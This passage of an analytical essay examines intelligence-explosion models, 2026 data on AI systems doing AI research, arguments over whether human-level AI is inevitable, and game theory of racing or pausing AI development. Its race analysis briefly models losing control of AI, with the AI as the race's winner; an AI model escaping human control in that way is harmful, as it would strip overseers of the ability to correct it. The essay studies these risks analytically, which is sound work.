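| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite | 40% |

When *p* is 0.5, the solution is $A=(1+0.05t)^2$. The first doubling takes about 8 years and the second nearly 12. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential and *A* doubles about every 7 years. When *p* is 2, the solution is $A=1/(1-0.1t)$. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years, when the formula reaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises with size.

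Any *p* above 1 gives such a date, but it can be far off. For *p* = 1.1 it is 100 years away, and after 10 years *A* is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth. Nobody could reliably distinguish the two curves using a decade of rough measurements.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers quotes, follows the pattern for *p* = 2. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the whole series ends within four years. Thorstad reports a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

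No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the formula must fail before the date it gives. An intelligence explosion only requires the formula to hold until machines are far more intelligent than people. The dispute is over whether *p* exceeds 1 and, if so, for how long.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where people catch the fish near the surface first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Machines would be better at some of this work, but Thorstad argues that good ideas would get harder for them to find too.

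He is probably right about the pond. Yet transistor counts kept doubling throughout those years, because companies increased their research effort enough to make up for the fall. If better AI adds to the effort that goes into AI research, the same thing could happen there without anyone hiring more people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to weigh these two forces. In their basic model *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, and *p* has two parts:

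$$p=s+r\,c$$

If *A* is 1 percent higher and research effort is unchanged, new improvements come *s* percent faster, or slower if *s* is negative. A 1 percent rise in *A* also makes AI systems *c* percent more capable, and systems that are 1 percent more capable speed up the discovery of improvements by *r* percent. Thorstad's fishing argument is about *s*, which economists have found to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Good's argument is about the product *rc*. If *s* were 0.4, an explosion would need *rc* to exceed 0.6. The decline in research productivity therefore means that an explosion needs a larger *rc*, but it doesn't rule one out.

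Bottlenecks could lower *r*. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI research could run short of human judgement, data, or chips for experiments, and *p* might then exceed 1 for a few years before dropping back. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Human review time has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Machines may learn to review code too, and a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips, but expanding the chip supply is slow because new factories take time to build.

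Physical limits seem a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them. Chalmers accepts that limits exist, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had brought humans close to them. Even if no cleverer algorithm were possible, he writes, faster and more numerous machines could come close to AI++. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. That example is less persuasive than it looks, because much of the project went into building uranium and plutonium factories, which quicker thinking would have sped up far less.

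Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the usual chess scale multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers concedes a similar problem with his own argument, which can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it.

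Technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that human beings could start runaway improvement. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he describes three types of mind. A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot build even a copy of itself. A Type 2 mind can build its equal but nothing substantially smarter. A Type 3 mind can build a smarter mind that can in turn build one smarter still. Kelly writes that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but still cannot make a mind smarter than its own. He says people assume they are Type 3 but might be Type 1.

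Another critic, Igor Aleksander, claimed that designing a superhuman mind requires complete knowledge of one's own. Chalmers replied that learning and artificial evolution can find routes that their designers don't understand. The Riemann proof partly supports Chalmers, since the people who trained Claude could not have written it themselves. Kelly's types also apply to single minds, whereas large organizations build AI systems, with much help from earlier machines. None of this shows that the organizations are Type 3. They have built machines that surpass people in some abilities, but no machine has yet built a better successor without them.

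### Why the threshold need not be parity

The feedback equation treats the human level like any other. Growth speeds up when *p* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, both before and after machines reach parity. Parity would therefore start an explosion only if something pushed *p* above 1 at about that time.

Chalmers allows that runaway improvement "need not start at the human level". He also restates his argument without referring to intelligence, using any ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating further systems with the same ability. Other abilities take off only if they are linked to that one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the self-improvement loop, so AI research could speed up on its own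 while machines made little progress in nursing or plumbing.

Machines reach parity on a list of abilities at the date *T*, when they match people at the last one. If AI research uses only some of the abilities on the list, machines will match people at all of those by *T* at the latest, and perhaps long before. If research takes mostly coding and mathematics, this may happen soon. But good research may also require judging which problems are worth pursuing and remembering what went wrong last month, and these could be among the last abilities that machines acquire.

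Parity is not sufficient either. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and that machines as good as human researchers double the research effort once. That doubles *k* from 0.1 to 0.2, so *A* reaches 4 after ten years instead of 2.25. Progress is much faster, but the yearly growth rate of *A* still falls over the decade, from 20 percent to 10. One good reason to think that parity makes an explosion more likely is that machine researchers, unlike people, get better and cheaper as *A* rises, so their arrival would raise *p* as well. But parity removes only the shortage of researchers, so any shortage of chips would remain.

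Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, states the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The numerator of *R* measures the feedback. An improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research by *a*, and a share χ of this gain survives testing and review and reaches the next system. The denominator, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of systems to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With constant values and no delays, his model reduces to the feedback equation with $p=1+\chi a-\sigma$, so *R* passes 1 exactly when *p* does.

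Whether gains grow or fade has little to do with the systems' level of intelligence. For example, if *a* = 0.6, σ = 0.4 and χ = 0.5, then *R* is 0.75 and gains fade. If the laboratory gets better at reviewing and using what its AI systems produce, so that χ rises to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2 and gains grow, although the systems are no more intelligent. Laboratories that copy from one another can pass the threshold together when none of them would pass it alone.

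Burtsev also finds that small gains cannot grow faster than a rate of $\ln R/T_d$ a year, however much computing a laboratory uses. Here *T*<sub>d</sub> is the delay before an improvement produces a better research system. With *R* at 1.2 and a delay of one year, the gains would take nearly four years to double. The ever-shorter doublings in Yudkowsky's argument therefore require the delay to keep shrinking.

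### How much AI research machines did in 2026

In 2026, companies began to publish figures on how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of ability cannot measure this effect, so the companies' figures are the main source. Outsiders cannot easily check them.

The best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions, which come from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. It "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and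 none was at AL5. Anthropic based these shares on internal records, including Slack messages.

If Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35 percent faster. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking results. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 estimated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Spending on AI has risen more steeply. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher there using almost no AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August, but it doesn't measure whether research output rose as well.

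A test by the evaluation group METR comes closer to measuring the output. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and cite several researchers who say that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. The contest record was a hard test for them, because people had already made the easy improvements.

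Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether AI speeds up AI research enough to cause runaway improvement. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration, without growth in human labour or computing, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of what is needed.

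That estimate is shaky, because engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing goes into running AI researchers. METR (2026), where two of the economists work, describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The 9 percent figure has also been rising. The same note says that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for growth faster than exponential or for research without people. By the loosest definition, it was well under way in 2026 at a company where people still supervised every part of the work that the company measured.

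## The argument that machines must equal humans sooner or later

Parity cannot set off anything unless it happens. Many writers on the Singularity assume that it will, and some call it inevitable. That word can mean at least four things:

- parity is possible in principle, so no law of physics or mathematics rules it out;
- parity is certain given enough time;
- parity is certain unless something stops it;
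- parity is certain by a stated date.

Each claim needs its own support. A tunnel under the Atlantic is possible in principle, for example, but there may never be one.

Chalmers defends two of the four. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he describes a vast space of possible minds, in which the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived fill only a tiny corner. This suggests that other minds are possible in principle, but not that anyone can build them. In his 2010 paper, he argues that human-level AI is certain unless something stops it. Prinz (2013), a philosopher who commented on the paper, summarizes its conclusion about the Singularity as "inevitable barring defeaters".

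Vinge remarked that the Singularity will happen if it can happen, moving directly from possibility in principle to certainty given enough time. Kurzweil makes the boldest claim, that it is certain by a stated date, and gives the dates 2029 and 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, he believes that a law of technological progress makes the Singularity inevitable. Bostrom claimed much less in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, defending only a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within 50 years.

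### Chalmers's first premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for his premise that there will be AI of at least human level. The emulation argument has three steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers bases step 1 on biology, since every organ seems to consist of parts that obey physical laws. For step 2, he argues that a computer can simulate the underlying physics as closely as anyone likes, and that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines. Step 3 is close to true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that an emulated brain might understand nothing, but it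 would still behave like a person.

The second step is the weak one, because a simulation can be possible and still need more computing power than anyone will ever build. A simulation that tracked every atom in a brain might be an example. When a commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, raised the brain's complexity, Chalmers replied with a rough timetable. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining details of neurons and the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

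In the popular idea of parity, the date *T* exists only if machines eventually match people at every ability on the list. The emulation argument, if it works, gives a reason to expect this, because an emulated person with a good enough robot body would match the original at all of them in a single system. The emulation might still fail HLMI's conditions on skill and cost.

The argument from evolution is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asked how it arose would live on such a planet, so their own existence is poor evidence that it arises easily. Shulman, Bostrom and Chalmers agree that octopuses provide some evidence that it does, since their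 intelligence evolved separately from ours, although it is far below the human level. In the end, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role".

The AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning, not from emulation or artificial evolution. This is consistent with Chalmers's two arguments, which are about whether people can reach human-level AI, not which method they will use. He also listed machine learning as another possible route.

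By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate halt.

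The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that it amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". This is unfair to the published version, which could be false even if no defeater arose. If people tried for a thousand years, in peace and with ample resources, and still could not build a human-level machine, Chalmers would be wrong.

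Pigliucci has a better case when resources are short. If an emulation needed more energy than people could supply, it would be unclear whether they lacked the capacity or had it and could not use it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that resource limits could count as either, and in his later reply he listed them among the defeaters. Counting more obstacles as defeaters makes his premise safer but less useful for predicting what will happen.

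### What "given enough time" requires

It is tempting to think that anything possible must happen if one waits long enough. Whether it must depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate of parity in year *i* is $h_i$, the chance that parity has arrived by the end of year *n* is

$$P(n)=1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

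Each bracketed term is the chance that one more year passes without parity. At a constant rate of 1 percent a year, the formula gives a 63 percent chance of parity within a century and over 99 percent within 500 years.

Now suppose the rate is 2 percent a year for the first decade, 1 percent for the second, half a percent for the third and so on. Early parity is more likely than in the first case, but the total probability of parity never rises above about 33 percent. A falling rate can still lead to certainty if it falls slowly enough. The last column of the table shows such a rate, 1/(49 + *n*) in year *n*, which also starts at 2 percent but takes 50 years to halve and another 100 to halve again.

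| Years | Constant 1% | 2%, halving every decade | 2%, falling slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 51% |
| 100 | 63% | 33% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 33% | 91% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% | 100% |

If an event's yearly chance is always below 100 percent, endless time makes the event certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. In the middle case, the chances shrink so quickly that they add up to only 40 percent, so the event may never happen.

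The yearly chance of reaching parity could dwindle if researchers tried the most promising ideas first and those failed. A long run of failure would also be evidence that the task was harder than people thought. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that parity is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1 percent chance that it arrives in any given year. The total probability of parity can then never exceed 90 percent. After a century without parity, this person should raise the probability that it is impossible from 10 percent to about 23 percent.

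The possibility of an event that permanently ends the research has a similar effect. If each year brings a 1 percent chance of parity and a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all such research, the probability that parity ever arrives is 1/1.2, or about 83 percent. So even if parity is certain unless something stops it, it may not be certain given enough time.

Nobody can measure the hazard rate of parity directly. Progress in 2025 and 2026 suggests that it has been rising, since machines have acquired abilities they lacked a few years ago. But the claim that parity is eventually certain also covers the years after current methods stop producing gains, and recent progress is much weaker evidence about those years.

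### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil does not rely on waiting. In 1999 he proposed a law of accelerating returns, which states that evolutionary systems, including technology, tend to change at an exponentially increasing rate because each advance helps to produce the next. In his simplest model, computing power *V* is proportional to the world's knowledge *W* of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

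$$V=aW,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=bV$$

Together these give $dW/dt=abW$, which is exponential growth. This is the feedback equation with *p* = 1, a value Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. If doubling the computing power made knowledge grow less than twice as fast, *p* would be below 1.

The law also concerns technology in general, so predicting parity by a given date requires the further premise that human-level intelligence will come soon after there is enough computing power. Chalmers doubted this in 2010 because he thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware. Pigliucci objected to extrapolating from computing power without understanding what causes the trend, and he thought nobody understood this in the case of intelligence.

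Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, thinks that such trends level off. Growth that looks exponential is often the early part of an S-curve, which has a ceiling *K*:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

When *N* is at 1 percent of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is only 1 percent lower than it would be without a ceiling, too small a difference to notice in rough data. At half the ceiling, the rate is 50 percent lower.

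Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one nears its limits. In computing, relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, while performance for a given price kept rising. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, grants that S-curves can follow one another this way but adds that periods of slow growth separate them. Suppose that performance doubles every two years for twenty years, a thousandfold gain, then stalls for ten years before growth resumes at the same rate. Any further gain would come ten years later than steady doubling predicts, so Kurzweil's date would be wrong.

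A successor may also fail to appear. If each handover had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row would be only 59 percent. Past handovers in computing are good evidence that a successor can appear, but they do not prove that one always will.

Modis also tested the idea of acceleration against history as a whole by counting milestone events. He calculated that an exponential pattern would put more milestones in the single year 2025 than in the entire twentieth century (Modis, 2012). In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that major milestones should have occurred in 2008, 2015 and 2018 under the exponential trend, but he had seen none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields.

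The count depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone, and somebody else might include the smartphone or the first large language models. Still, nobody could plausibly find a century's worth of milestones in 2025. This is strong evidence against steady acceleration across all of history, but much weaker evidence against exponential growth in computing, which Kurzweil's argument for machine intelligence depends on.

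### Arguments that parity is impossible

Parity can be inevitable only if it is possible in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are more than machines. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas took a machine to be such a set of rules and argued that a person can see that the unprovable statement is true, so no machine can equal a person. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a related argument.

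The usual reply is that the person sees only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. People often cannot tell whether a complicated set of rules is consistent. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) accepts that human reasoning, if modeled as a finite formal system, has the same limit as a language model.

Chalmers adds that even if Lucas and Penrose were right about computers, their argument would not rule out human-level AI. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these would still be physical processes, and people might build a device that used them. Chalmers accepts that human-level AI might be impossible if some nonphysical part of the mind affected behaviour and nobody could reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

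There is also little sign that Gödel's limit matters in practice. If Lucas was right about what a machine is, there must be true statements that GPT-5 cannot prove, yet it got full marks in mathematics on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Gödel's unprovable statements are not part of the mathematics that a well-educated adult learns.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that human thought does not work by applying explicit rules to symbols. Most AI programs of the time worked that way, and they ran into the trouble he expected. But as Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of machine, such as a network of simple units that learn. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are networks of that kind, so their success means that his view of thought is no longer a reason to think parity impossible, though it is not evidence against the view itself.

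Dreyfus also stressed bodily skill, and LeCun's complaint about self-driving cars suggests that machines still lag there. Chalmers replies to critics who emphasize the body that people can give an AI one. This shows only that the need for a body is no obstacle in principle, since a robot with hands may still be unable to use them well.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer. Conversation is one of their main examples, because its course depends on endless details of context.

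Parity does not require a model that can predict what a given person will say next week, which may be impossible. A machine would equal people if it were as capable as they are, even if it never did exactly what any of them would have done. Similarly, a weather simulation can produce storms that behave like real ones, even though it cannot predict which storms will occur next year. Machine learning also lets developers build a capable system without first modelling the brain.

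GPT-4.5 passed for human in most of its five-minute chats, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument but does not refute it. Friends draw on years of shared history when they talk, and a short test between strangers barely measures that ability.

### Whether learning to be human-like takes too long

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building human-like AI from data is out of reach, even if it is possible in principle. The proof is aimed at people who call artificial general intelligence inevitable. To illustrate the distinction, the paper quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's observation that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

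They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with ideal working conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has yet invented. The resulting program *A* only has to do slightly better than chance:

$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation, $B_s$ is the set of things people might do in it, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the score from choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as the complexity of the situations, *n*, increases. If 2 replies out of 1,000 were human-like, random choice would score 0.2 percent, and Ingenia's program would need to score only slightly higher.

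The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for finding such programs. Someone supplies a different kind of data, strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 1 or 0, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Ingenia runs the method on this data and tests the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, the first case holds. If repeated attempts fail, the second almost certainly does.

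But an earlier theorem shows that telling the two cases apart is intractable. On a standard assumption in computer science, the time required becomes astronomical as the strings get longer, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can be no more than a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously.

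Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. A method might learn well from what people say and do but learn nothing from other data, such as the output of a code designed to look random. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

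Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the flaw. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "ImageNet labels", the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, yet machines learned to do so years ago. They succeeded partly because their designers chose a type of network that suits natural images. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure, which a suitable learning method might exploit.

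Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One might appeal to the fact that people can follow algorithms, some of which are very hard to learn from their results alone. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper for such work. If the data included their written steps, learning might be much easier.

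Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, but it does not show that learning to be human-like is feasible. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They are also right that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if it can feasibly be carried out.

The results of 2025 and 2026 have not changed their minds. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, van Rooij and Guest warn of AI's "history of conflating artifacts for theories of cognition, or even minds themselves". The claim is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, so no list of successes could refute it. But even a sound proof would concern machines that behave *like* people, whereas parity requires machines that do as well as people. A chess program can win with moves that no human player would have chosen, and a machine could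 likewise match people at every task on a list while doing most of them in ways that no person would.

### What Walsh's six arguments are about

In 2016, the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, or by about 2046 to 2056. The six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) are mainly about runaway growth in intelligence, which he calls "the Singularity", rather than parity with humans.

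| Argument | Claim | Bearing on parity |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent | Faster computers alone may not bring parity |
| Anthropocentric | The human level is not a special tipping point | None |
| Meta-intelligence | Doing a task well differs from getting better at learning | Learning methods might level off below the human level |
| Diminishing returns | Later improvements are smaller or harder to find | Could delay parity |
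| Limits of intelligence | Natural laws may cap intelligence | None, since people already reach the human level |
| Computational complexity | Some problems defeat even exponential growth | Little, since they defeat people too |

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), who leans towards expecting runaway growth, also points out in *The Singularity May Be Near*, his reply to Walsh, that Walsh does not dispute superhuman AI. Walsh mentions older objections to machine intelligence, such as the claim that machines cannot be creative, but does not press them. His passage on diminishing returns bears most directly on parity. In it he cites the "complexity brake", Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's idea that the mind gets harder to understand as research goes deeper.

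The meta-intelligence argument is the most out of date. Walsh wrote that deep learning had not improved itself and that humans had made every improvement to its algorithms. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by Claude in 2026 suggest that this is no longer quite true. Yet the models' small contributions in METR's contest suggest that Walsh was right to distinguish skill at a task from skill at improving AI. He also worried that learning methods would level off. The evidence for this is weaker in mathematics, where scores rose quickly between GPT-4 and GPT-5, than in driving, where machines still need people in some conditions.

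## Whether people could prevent or put off parity

Even if people can build machines that equal them, they might decide not to. Chalmers counts such a decision as a defeater, so his argument allows for it. Anyone who calls parity inevitable without that qualification has to explain why people won't stop. The usual explanation is that anyone who stopped while others carried on would be at too great a disadvantage.

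Halting AI development for some years might delay parity, say from 2035 to 2040, but preventing it would require a halt that never ends. If a worldwide ban had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years and an 8 percent chance of lasting 50. Such a ban could delay parity a great deal, but it would probably not prevent it unless the yearly risk of collapse kept shrinking.

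### The race argument

The argument that nobody can afford to stop has three premises:

1. Whoever builds the machines first wins a large prize, in money or power.
2. If we don't build them, a rival will.
3. Nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

Vinge used this reasoning against laws that forbid automation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also uses it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would build AI first.

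In the table, we and a rival each decide whether to build. The first number in each cell is what we get, and the second is what the rival gets. The numbers are invented to make the argument easier to check, and mainly their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **We build** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building gets us 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. We therefore do better by building, whatever we expect the rival to do, and the same is true for the rival. Both sides end up with 1, although both would have had 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

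### What would change the result

If the prize for building alone were 2.5 instead of 5, neither side would gain by breaking a mutual restraint. Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the prize may be smaller than AI companies believe. Competitors copy techniques and hire each other's staff, so the first company with a self-improving model might lead by only a month or two. But a two-month lead could be decisive if an intelligence explosion happened in that time, so the race argument is much stronger for someone who already expects one.

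The danger of the machines also changes the payoffs. In an ordinary arms race one side can win, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, points out that the winner of this one may be the AI itself. Suppose that building carries a 20 percent chance of losing control of the machines, whether one side builds or both, and that this would leave each side with −10, even a side that held back. Building alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the table becomes:

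| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **We build** | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

Now each side does best by doing whatever the other does. We do better to hold back if we think the rival is more than 44 percent likely to hold back, and to build if we think it is less likely. Any danger above about 13 percent has this effect, as long as both sides believe it is that high. A rival who put the danger at 5 percent would still prefer to build. If a race led both sides to cut corners, and this raised the danger from 20 to 30 percent, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

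Verification can end the race even if nobody thinks the machines are dangerous. Take the first table again, and suppose that both sides agree to hold back but each will start building if it catches the other cheating. A cheat who escapes notice gets 5. One whom the other side catches early enough to catch up gets only 1. If the chance of being caught in time is *d*, cheating is worth

$$5(1-d)+1\cdot d=5-4d,$$

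which is less than 3 whenever *d* is above one-half. So the two sides don't need a world government to punish cheats. They need inspectors with a better than even chance of finding a secret project in time.

Controlling advanced chips might make that possible, because few companies can produce them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading chips. Governments that controlled these two companies' sales could limit, and roughly count, the chips that go into large data centres. The United States already restricts what China can buy, though it licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the article's term for AI).

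A limit on chips delays parity, but it could prevent parity only if governments kept tightening it or algorithms stopped improving. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Suppose inspectors hold a secret project to a hundredth of the computing power that parity would take with present algorithms. If the computing power needed for parity halves every year, the project would have enough in less than seven years. China could also learn to make the chips itself. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

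### Technologies that people have held back

Grace answers the race argument mainly with history. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", though people tend to see technology as a path it must follow. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, from nuclear energy to human cloning. She presents these examples as guesses, and some are more convincing than others.

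Fracking is a weak example, because France banned it but American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest oil producer. The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, was short. Biologists called for it in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California the next year. By 1978, researchers had engineered bacteria that made human insulin. Grace also cites a ban by American regulators on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, a long delay to something valuable, but no other country produced a vaccine in those years either, so the science was probably hard as well.

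Weapons treaties show how much such agreements depend on verification. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does have inspectors, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Grace rightly calls this an impressive feat of coordination. But the treaty limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. Preventing parity would be more like preventing the first atomic bomb, because a single builder is enough to bring parity about.

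Grace's strongest example is human cloning. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and there is still no confirmed human clone. Countries have managed this without a worldwide treaty. A related restraint, on editing the genes of babies, has held less well. A scientist in China did it and went to prison. Grace thinks that genetic changes could make a country more competitive, so rivalry should have pushed countries towards them. But a genetically altered child takes about twenty years to grow up, so the benefit would be smaller and come later than the one AI companies expect from their work.

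She also notes that nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. The delay suggests that economic pressure can be surprisingly weak, but it is an example of neglect, which is not happening with AI.

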